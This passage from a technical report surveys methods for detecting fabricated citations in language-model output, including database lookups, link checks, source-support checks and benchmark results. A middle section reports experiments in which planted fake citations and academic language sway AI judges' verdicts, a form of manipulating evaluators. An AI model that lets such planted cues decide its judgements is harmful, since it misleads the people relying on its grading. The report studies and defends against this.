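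The impossibility result is also weaker for citations, because it concerns whether a model ever makes a mistake, while a citation check judges one reference at a time. For a single reference, correct examples alone are enough in the limit, because the detector can call the reference invented until it appears among the examples and real from then on. The literature up to a given date is also finite. If the detector can rely on that, it can guess that the only real references are those it has seen so far, which will be correct once it has seen them all.

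Neither strategy shows when the examples are complete, though. Until they are, the detector may label a real citation "invented" only because it isn't among the examples yet, the same mistake closed-book checkers make with obscure papers. A detector with complete examples has a full catalogue and is looking citations up in it.

The theorem about labelled errors doesn't show that a realistic number of labelled fakes would be enough to train a good checker. Labelled examples may still help if they are citations. Naboulsi's classifier, which takes a model's internal activations as input, separated real from fabricated citations when it was trained on citations (AUC 0.886), but not when it was trained on general true and false statements.

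### How models react to claims with citations

Developers often ask a model to judge a whole answer, and a citation that the model can't check may still affect its verdict. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) studied a related question in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. Their experiment, AuthorityBench, used 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half of them true. They attached real or fabricated citations to the claims, producing 220,564 prompts split about equally among the four combinations of true or false claim and real or fabricated citation. They also presented each claim without a citation for comparison.

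Seven models responded to these prompts, three small ones to the full set and the other four to a sample of 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct label for each claim and marked the responses as hallucinated or not. So AuthorityBench measures how often a model gets a claim wrong when the claim comes with a citation. The seven models did not grade or compare answers, and their task was not to detect fabricated citations.

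Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT 5.4 mini's rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 13.0% to 16.3%. Real citations also raised the rate in six of the seven models. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini made more mistakes on true claims with fabricated citations and fewer on false ones, which is what one would expect if a citation made them more likely to reject any claim. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more mistakes on both kinds. Simple trust in citations doesn't explain these results, because a model that trusted citations would accept true claims more readily when they had one. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation prompts closer scrutiny in some model families and works as an endorsement in others.

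Khurana and colleagues say every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 24% of those and on 42% of false claims with no citation. The most striking error rates, up to about 78%, are for general knowledge. The "real" citations in that field came from papers in the other three fields and didn't match the claims, so its results give little evidence about how real and fabricated citations compare.

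### Fake citations in graded answers

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested grading itself. Six models each chose the better of two answers, and then chose again after a language model had added a fake citation to one of them. The test used 150 pairs. Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason at all, so the fair comparison is with a second run in which nothing changed:

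| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake citation added | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

With so few pairs, the differences for Claude-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo could easily be chance, but the effect on ChatGPT is too large for that. The percentages count verdict changes in either direction, but in the cases Ye and colleagues describe, the judge openly preferred answers with citations, even fake ones. Fake web addresses had less effect than fake books or quotations.

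A judge that takes little off for factual errors may also take little off for made-up sources. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered one model's answers in several ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Getting an important fact wrong in every answer lowered the score by 13%, while shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63% and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The test covered one judge on one benchmark, and the alterations did not target citations.

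### Warning the judge

Newer judges are still vulnerable. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. They had a model add invented citations and academic language to the wrong answer and rewrite the correct one in a casual or hesitant tone. In one pair, the wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%, while the correct answer says that nothing in particular happens.

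They then tried two remedies. One was a warning in the instructions that citations and academic language don't make an answer correct. The other was a second pass, in which the judge looked for bias in its first verdict and then decided again. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer:

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
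| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Under ordinary instructions, Gemma 4 did no better than a coin toss.

The hesitant tone of the correct answers could explain some of these mistakes. Yin and colleagues also ran a version in which the correct answers again sounded unsure, while the wrong ones sounded certain and had no citations. The three judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% on that version without any help, so the citations and academic language probably account for much of the difference, although the test can't separate their effects.

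Self-critique worked less well than the warning. Of the 106 mistakes Claude Opus 4.6 made under ordinary instructions, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique 28. When self-critique failed, it typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still found no bias, on the grounds that the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

It is hard to tell how much the warning improved the judges' judgement. In every pair, the answer with the citation was the wrong one, so a judge that always picked the other answer would have scored 100%. Some of the gain may come from marking down citations in general, which would also penalize correct answers with good sources. The warning also includes an instruction to ignore whether an answer has references, so a judge that follows it can't give credit for a real one.

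## Looking up whether the source exists

A lookup compares a citation with an independent record, such as the details a publisher registered for an article. It can therefore help show whether a source exists, even if the source is too new or obscure for a language model to remember. But the lookup has to find the right record, and some real sources have no record in the places it searches.

### From a reference to a verdict

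A program that checks a reference list typically goes through six steps:

1. It finds the references and separates them from one another.
2. It splits each one into fields: authors, title, year, journal or conference, and any identifier.
3. It queries one or more indexes, such as Crossref, PubMed, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex (which covers most fields) or DBLP (for computer science). For a court case, it would search an index of case law by the parties' names or by volume and page.
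4. It scores the records that come back by their similarity to the reference and keeps the best one.
5. It compares the fields of that record with those of the reference.
6. It labels the reference real, fabricated or unverifiable.

Mistakes in the first two steps can make a correct reference look wrong. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, list inaccurate extraction from PDF files among the common problems of the five programs they tested. Kim and colleagues found a similar bug in their own software, which dropped the last author from lists of the form "A, B, & C". Their checker flagged correct references for having incomplete author lists. It also flagged some bad references for this reason instead of the real one, so the bug raised both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

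The fourth step has to tolerate small differences, because people shorten and mistype titles. The checker that Kim and colleagues developed alongside their benchmark, bibtex-updater, scores each record by

score = 0.7·*T* + 0.3·*A*

Here *A* is the number of authors that the reference and the record share, divided by the number of different authors across both. *T* is the similarity of the two titles after the program sorts the words in each alphabetically. A common measure of this similarity is twice the number of characters that the titles share in the same order, divided by their combined length.

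Kim and colleagues give the example of "Attention Is All You Want", a false version of the title "Attention Is All You Need". Each has 25 characters, counting spaces, and they share 22 in order, so *T* is 44/50 = 0.88. A program that accepts any title with *T* above 0.85 would miss the error. A higher threshold would catch it, but would also reject more correct references that omit a subtitle or use different punctuation. Some of bibtex-updater's false alarms had this cause.

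Comparing the other fields causes false alarms too. A program may fail to match "ACM Trans. Graph." to *ACM Transactions on Graphics*. A journal may publish an article online in one year and in print the next, and medical references often give only authors' initials. On a test set from biomedicine and other areas of computer science, bibtex-updater flagged 37.5% of the good references. When Kim and colleagues then took biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023 and replaced their details with those in Crossref, the false-positive rate fell to 11.2%, but the program returned no verdict on 71% of these papers.

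*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels a reference fake unless its title, authors, identifier, venue and year all match the record, allowing for differences in name format and for preprints that later appeared elsewhere. Small errors add up under this rule. A program that matched each field of a good reference correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would still flag about 5% of good references, because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

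The comparison is necessary even when a reference has a working DOI, since the DOI may belong to another work.

The program needs the label "unverifiable" because many references neither match a record nor contradict one. On Kim and colleagues' main public set of 1,119 references, bibtex-updater left 154 undecided, and its scores depend on how one counts them:

| Undecided references | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
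|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Counted as real | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Counted as fabricated | 98.7% | 14.0% |

These figures imply that about 17% of the bad references and 10% of the good ones ended up undecided. If only 2% of all references were bad, fewer than 4% of the undecided ones would be bad.

### When a database has no record

Every index is incomplete, so a real paper may be missing from any one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters. They searched for each of the 1,119 references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, and counted a database as confirming a reference if it returned a title that was at least 85% similar. They then applied three rules to the same search results. The last column gives the precision that each rule would have at a base rate of 2%:

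| Flag a reference if it is missing from | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one database | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2.3% |
| at least two | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| all three | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

A calculation shows why the first rule does so badly. Suppose each of the three databases lacks a third of all real papers, independently of the others. Then about 70% of real papers, or 1 − (2/3)³, are missing from at least one database, but only about 4%, or (1/3)³, are missing from all three.

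The strictest rule misses most bad references because many of them have a real title. If a reference gives the right title but the wrong authors, a title search will still find the paper. bibtex-updater does better by flagging both references it can't find anywhere and references that contradict the record it finds. It detected 82.0% of bad references, with about the same share of false positives as the strictest rule.

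Recent papers are harder to look up. Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar take weeks or months to add new preprints, while arXiv has the preprints immediately but not the versions that conferences and journals publish. But models that work from memory do far worse on new papers. When Kim and colleagues gave eleven such models genuine biomedical papers from 2026, each model flagged at least 94% of them, usually on the grounds that 2026 was in the future.

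A failed query can also look like a missing paper. Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key throughout this experiment, so they used only three databases. A program that treats such a rejection as "no record found" will flag real papers. The researchers also tried to test HaRC, a checker that relies on Google Scholar, but Google Scholar blocked its requests, and HaRC couldn't finish even one reference in 150 seconds. With a different setting, it finished in seconds without giving a verdict or reporting an error.

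### Dead links and invented links

Chatbots often cite web pages, most of which have no bibliographic record. A program can request the page, but an error doesn't show whether the page has disappeared or never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate these cases with the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. Their test, published in April 2026, works like this:

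1. Request the page. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, count the link as dead.
2. Make an exception for error 403, which means that the server refused access. Many sites refuse all automated requests.
3. Ask the Wayback Machine whether it has a copy of the page from any date.
4. If it does, the page once existed. If it doesn't, count the link as invented.

They applied the test to answers that ten commercial systems had given to a set of 100 research questions:

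| System | Links | Dead | Dead, no archived copy ("invented") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
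| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

All of these systems have since had successors, so the rates may be out of date.

Deep research systems search in many steps and write long reports. Rao and colleagues pooled the links from the two in the table and found that 10.7% were invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight other systems. But nearly three quarters of the pooled links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's research agent had a lower rate than six of the eight systems with ordinary search. The difference may reflect Gemini's agent more than research agents in general.

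The four GPT models produced about 109 dead links, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote addresses without taking them from search results, though they couldn't see inside the systems. In contrast, about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had an archived copy, which suggests that it was citing real pages from an out-of-date search index.

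The rates of invented links that Rao and colleagues report could be too high, although they describe them as lower bounds. Many real pages have no copy in the Wayback Machine, and when one of these disappears, the test counts its address as invented. They acknowledge this in a footnote. The test can also count an invented address as live, because some sites redirect requests for non-existent pages to their home page.

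Blocked pages can change the results even more. In a second experiment, 8.2% of 168,021 links from three newer models were dead. GPT-5.1's rate was 8.5%, but 18.2% of its links went to Reddit, which limits automated requests. The researchers counted all the Reddit links as live after checking some by hand. If they had counted them as dead, GPT-5.1's rate would have been 26.7%. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 17.0% of links returned error 403, mostly from academic publishers, but nearly all such pages opened in a real browser.

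They also released urlhealth, a short program for the test, and let models use it to correct their own answers. By their count, this reduced dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in the same results, they classed 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, so the 0.6% can't include all of those. About a fifth of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude remained unclassified. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, often suggested the same bad links again after urlhealth had flagged them.

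### Comparing checkers on the same references

Kim and colleagues released HALLMARK in July 2026 and have since added results from September. It contains 2,526 references in BibTeX, a common format for bibliographies. Of these, 1,036 are correct, mostly papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 have errors of 14 types, which the researchers grouped by how much work a person would need to find them:

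| Work needed | Types of error |
|---|---|
| One check | DOI that doesn't work; non-existent venue; placeholder authors; future date |
| Comparing several fields | Real authors with an invented title; wrong venue; wrong authors; preprint cited as a published paper; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; most authors left out |
| Careful matching | Title wrong by a word or two; wholly invented but realistic work; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

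The researchers made most of the bad references by altering real ones. A language model wrote some of the others, they wrote some by hand to evade checkers, and 108 came from real papers.

These are the results for some of the checkers on the main public set. The precision assumes a base rate of 2%:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
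| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
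| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35.3% |

The DOI check tests only whether a DOI works. It can't check a reference that has no DOI, and it passes a real DOI attached to the wrong paper. It caught 57% of the errors that need only one check, but about 10% of the others.

The results for models working from memory can change with the test date and the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on these references rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, although the researchers used the same model name and prompt. On a sample of 150 references, shortening the prompt reduced GPT-5.1's rate from 58.0% to 21.2%.

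Giving models a lookup tool raised their detection rates but didn't make their flags much more reliable. In runs from May, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could use bibtex-updater. Kim and colleagues say this happened because the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. Models can also disregard a correct lookup. When the researchers put bibtex-updater's findings for every reference into GPT-5.1's prompt, GPT-5.1 caught only 48% of the references with the wrong authors, while the program alone had caught 98.5%.

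The last row shows a two-stage cascade, in which the program settles the references it can and passes the rest to a language model with search tools. Of the 1,119 references, 237 went to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 151, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided. The researchers counted the undecided ones as flagged, so the second stage made almost no difference here. Flagging all 237 without running the model would have added only two flags.

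Kim and colleagues treat the cascade's result as an upper bound, because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories partly match the program's own checks. For a fairer test, on references not created to test a checker, they converted 341 of the journal references that Walters and Wilder had collected from ChatGPT, of which 169 were bad. The program caught all 139 invented works but only 3 of the 12 real papers with the wrong authors. In the cases it missed, it found the real title and then accepted the record without checking the authors again.

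GPT-5.1 did much better with bibtex-updater on this set than on HALLMARK. It caught 97.5% of the bad references and flagged 4.5% of the good ones, leaving 22 of the 341 undecided. Lookup tools therefore don't always lead a model to flag too many good references. But these were journal articles, which databases cover well. The researchers had left out books, chapters and websites, about a third of the original collection, because the databases couldn't confirm them.

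### Tests of other lookup tools

Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found problems in 33 of them, and then ran five free tools on the same references. Their counts give these rates:

| Tool | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

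HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags were no better than chance. This may be partly because its developer designed it for one conference's paper format. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document, but all five tools flagged more than a quarter of the good references. Naboulsi's results were also poor. Structured lookup alone matched one person's labels on 46% of 50 citations.

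*CiteAudit* reports much better results for its own system. The system first compares a reference with those it has already verified, then searches the web, and finally tries Google Scholar and publishers' pages if the web search doesn't settle the matter. Shi and colleagues tested it on 6,086 references, for which they had made the fake ones by altering real references, and on 3,356 references from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources:

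| Checker | Detection, altered set | False positives, altered set | Detection, real set | False positives, real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

CiteAudit's low rate of false positives on real manuscripts is encouraging. At a base rate of 2%, about 27% of its flags would be right. However, these figures come from its developers. The system also accepts a reference without any search if it is similar enough to one it verified before, which looks risky because a title that is wrong by a single word could get through.

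Shi and colleagues conclude that the altered references are a good stand-in for real ones because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught the same share of fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out good references wrongly flagged as fake. GPTZero's false-positive rate was almost three times as high on the real set, and GPT-5.2's rose from zero to nearly half. Someone who chose a checker by its results on the altered set could easily have picked GPT-5.2.

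They also found that commercial models didn't reliably search even when told to, and that it was hard to tell where the models' evidence came from.

### How many flags would be right

At a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of *D* to *F*. For at least half of the flags to be right, *D*/*F* must be at least (1 − *b*)/*b*, which is 49 when *b* is 2%. Even a checker that caught every bad reference would have to flag no more than about 2% of the good ones. In Kim and colleagues' test, the ratio was about 27 for the cascade and 0.476/0.050, or about 9.5, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is why Gemini's precision was about 16%.

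The real base rate may be well below 2%. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit that estimated the share of hallucinated references in four archives in 2025. If the checkers kept the same *D* and *F* on these references, their precision would be:

| Archive | Estimated base rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN (mostly social science) | 1.91% | 16% | 34% |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3.6% | 9.5% |
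| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 2.0% | 5.3% |

The base rates are uncertain. The audit counted references whose titles it couldn't match in large databases, and subtracted the share that was already unmatchable before language models came into use. Its estimate for PubMed Central is about one reference in 370. The audit in *The Lancet* found about one in 24,000 in the same archive, but it covered a longer period, included only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and required stronger evidence for each one.

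If 18% of a chatbot's references were invented, as with GPT-4 in 2023, about 85% of the cascade's flags would be right. A flag is therefore much more reliable for a chatbot's answer than for a typical published paper.

### What counts as a bad reference

Precision also depends on the definition of "bad". In four of HALLMARK's 14 types, the cited work exists and the reference describes it wrongly: the wrong venue, a preprint cited as a published paper, an author list cut short, or a preprint with the wrong venue and year. These make up 27% of the bad references in HALLMARK's second public set. Kim and colleagues scored 20 checkers on this set in three ways, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for guessing:

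| How they treated the four types | bibtex-updater | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| As errors to catch | 0.738 | 0.941 |
| Left out | 0.845 | 0.936 |
| As good references | 0.688 | 0.668 |

The cascade drops below bibtex-updater in the last row because it flags 99% of these references, while the program alone flags 60%. A copy editor would want those flags, but someone looking for invented sources would consider them false positives. Changing the definition changed the rank of 16 of the 20 checkers.

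The line between a faulty reference and a hallucinated one is also debatable. Kim and colleagues say that the other ten types cover works that don't exist, but those types include real papers listed with a broken DOI or the wrong authors. Under the more lenient instructions for the machine-learning conference ICML, a reference counts as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title.

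A checker can avoid part of this problem by reporting more than a yes or no, so that readers can decide which errors matter. *CiteCheck*'s labels distinguish wrong details from a missing publication, and *CiteAudit* reports which field doesn't match the record.

### Looking up the four example citations

The four example citations, which looked alike to format rules, would give these results in a lookup:

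| | Sound | Misattributed | False title | Wholly invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by title | exact match | exact match | no match | no match |
| Search by authors | same paper | same paper | Walters and Wilder's real paper | no match |
| Year and journal | agree | agree | agree with the real paper | nothing to compare |
| Verdict | real | real | fabricated | fabricated |

For the sound citation, the lookup would also supply the missing article number, 14045, and a DOI.

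The false-title citation is harder to classify. Its authors match those of the real paper, so *A* is 1 and contributes 0.3 to bibtex-updater's score. For the score to reach 0.85, the titles would need a similarity of about 0.79, and "Phantom reading lists" falls far below that. But a program that relied more on authors, year and journal could match the citation to the real paper and report only a wrong title, even though the citation is a fabrication by Walters and Wilder's rule.

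An empty search is strong evidence against the wholly invented citation, because *Scientific Reports* is a large journal whose articles have DOIs and appear in the main indexes. If the reference had been to a book chapter or a local report, an empty search would only have justified "unverifiable". HALLMARK has categories for wholly invented references and for those with real authors and invented titles, and bibtex-updater caught every example of both in the main public set. GPT-5.1, working from memory, caught 93% of the wholly invented references and 89% of those with real authors.

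The misattributed citation passes every step because its reference is correct and the program doesn't check the claim attached to it. The lookup does find the paper's DOI, which a reader or another program can use to check what Walters and Wilder reported.

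## Reading the source to see whether it supports the claim

A lookup can find Walters and Wilder's paper for the misattributed example citation, but only the paper's text can show that the claim is wrong. A surface checker reads only the answer, which a model could write identically whether or not the source existed. A checker that also has the source's text is better placed because its input changes with the source, so its verdict can depend on what the source contains.

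### When the documents come with the question

Checking is easiest when a user supplies the documents with the question, or a search program supplies them before the model answers. In the second arrangement, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, the program searches an index and puts the best matches into the model's prompt, with instructions to answer from them and cite them.

Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes one way for academic search tools to rule out invented sources:

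1. A program labels the records it has retrieved R1, R2 and so on.
2. The model writes its answer and puts these labels after its claims.
3. A script compares each label with the list. If a label isn't on it, the model has to try again.
4. Ordinary code replaces the labels with full references and links.

The model doesn't have to write a title or a DOI, so it has little opportunity to invent one. In an informal test, Tay took 50 references from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and ran them through a reference checker. The checker matched 93 and flagged the other seven, which were all real works with faulty records. But if the index contains a fake paper, the script will accept a citation to it.

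A program can also test quotations by searching the document for the quoted words. The test is exact if the program ignores differences in line breaks, hyphens and quotation marks, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF.

But a verbatim quotation can still mislead. Suppose a report says, "Residents believed that the water was unsafe, but every sample met the standard." An answer that quotes only "the water was unsafe" would pass a check for whether the quoted words appear in the source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in research agents by having a language model judge whether the whole document supported each snippet that an agent had copied from it. In two systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the snippets failed, although all were verbatim.

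Even a fair quotation may not answer the question. If the samples in the report date from 1998, they don't show whether the water is safe now. A model can also label a fact from R2 as R1, and the script will accept it because both records are on the list.

### From a claim to a verdict

Most answers paraphrase their sources, so a checker has to decide whether a source supports a sentence that doesn't appear in it. Automatic checkers typically do this in four steps.

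Checkers that read the source start by splitting the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For example, "It fell to 18% with the newer model" can't be checked until "it" is replaced with what fell and the model is named. The checker also has to decide which claims a citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often intend this, but if some of those sentences are the model's own commentary, the checker will wrongly test them against the source.

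Next, the checker fetches the source. SAFE, an older method, reads only the snippets a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim because the supporting sentence is further down the page. The judge in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) downloads whole web pages and PDFs, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has made five attempts.

The third step is to find the right passage, since many sources are too long to compare with a claim at once. Fan and colleagues keep the roughly 1,500 words most similar to the claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, instead cut the text into overlapping 600-character windows and accept the claim if any window supports it. They warn that reading only the beginning of a passage can make the share of unsupported citations look several times higher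 than it is.

Windows cause other mistakes. In Rashkin and colleagues' example about George Harrison's age, his birth date and his album's date might fall into different windows, and neither window alone would support the claim. Each extra window also gives the checker another chance to accept a bad claim. If the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each window, independently of the others, it will accept a bad claim about 63% of the time when the source has 100 windows (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

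Finally, the checker decides whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Some checkers use a small model trained for this task, and others prompt a large general one. Counting shared words doesn't work. Goo and colleagues tried it on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people have compared with passages from the literature. They divided the number of words that a claim and its passage share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average was 0.064 for passages that support the claim and 0.055 for passages that contradict it. A trained checker separated the two groups much better, with average scores of 0.83 and 0.50.

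For the misattributed example citation, the checker can reject the claim once it finds what Walters and Wilder report about asking ChatGPT to verify references. The two fabricated citations have no source to read.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures of support are now standard. Both come from ALCE, a test that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in 2023 (Chaganti, 2026, *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*).

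Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, excluding sentences that need no citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they are attached to.

Take a short answer with three claims and four citations:

| Claim | Cited sources | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references in a 2023 test. | Walters and Wilder | yes |
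| GPT-4 invented 18% in that test, and ChatGPT-5 invented about 7% in a 2026 one. | Walters and Wilder; Bernstein and colleagues | only together |
| Asking ChatGPT to check its own references removes most of the fabricated ones. | Walters and Wilder | no |

The sources support two of the three claims, so citation recall is 67%. Each source for the middle claim supports only half of it, so citation precision depends on whether partial support counts. If a citation counts whenever the claim needs it, three of the four citations are good and precision is 75%. If every citation has to support the whole claim alone, only the first one counts and precision is 25%. Onweller and colleagues judge each pairing of a claim and a source separately, which is closer to the stricter rule. Recall would rise to 75% if the checker split the middle claim into two.

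The two measures detect different faults. If the model deleted the last citation but kept the claim it was attached to, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 67%. If it added an irrelevant paper to the first claim, precision would fall to 60% and recall wouldn't change.

Neither measure shows whether the answer cites the sources it should. Chaganti uses the same two names for different measures, which do show this. Given a list of correct papers, Chaganti's citation recall is the share of the list that the answer cites, and citation precision is the share of the answer's cited papers that are on the list.

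### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues reported separate scores for links, topics and facts. They gave 130 research questions to agents built on 14 models and applied three tests to each citation in the resulting reports. "Link works" means that a program could open the page. "Relevant" means that a language model judged the page to be on the same topic as the claim, after seeing at most 5,000 characters of it. "Facts supported" means that a language model found the facts in the claim to be supported by the page or consistent with it. These are the results for some of the models:

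| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

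GPT-5.4 tied for first on links, with only one of its 2,159 failing, but came tenth of the 14 on facts. A developer who tested only links would have got a very misleading picture.

A claim could fail the fact test because the page didn't mention it or because the judge was uncertain, so a failure doesn't mean that the claim is false. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

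They also varied how many times two of the agents could use their tools. The share of citations whose facts the page supported fell as the limit rose:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

That is an average fall of 42 percentage points, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources. The figures for two calls may rest on very few citations, since 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. Agents that search more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

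Sources seem to support more of a model's claims when the model reads more of each source. Chaganti had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write cited summaries on 63 research topics. The sources supported 45% of its cited claims when it saw 400 characters of each retrieved source, and 58% when it saw 1,500. A model that has seen only the start of a paper probably has to guess at the rest.

### Disagreement about which citations to flag

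The figures above depend on the model that acts as judge, and judges can differ a great deal. In July 2026, Goo and colleagues compared five checkers on 208 SciFact claims with human labels. In this report's terms, their results were:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
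| DeBERTa | 97% | 75% |

The strict checkers catch nearly all the unsupported claims but also reject at least half of the supported ones. AttrScore, the most lenient, misses almost half of the unsupported claims.

Goo and colleagues then ran three of the checkers on 300 cited sentences written by research agents. Each pair of checkers gave the same verdict on 83% to 92% of the sentences, which sounds reassuring. But these checkers accepted most of the sentences, so they could agree often without agreeing on what to flag. A better measure for flags is

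agreement on flags = 2 × (flagged by both) / (flagged by the first + flagged by the second)

which is 1 if two checkers flag exactly the same sentences and 0 if they have no flags in common. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Checkers | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
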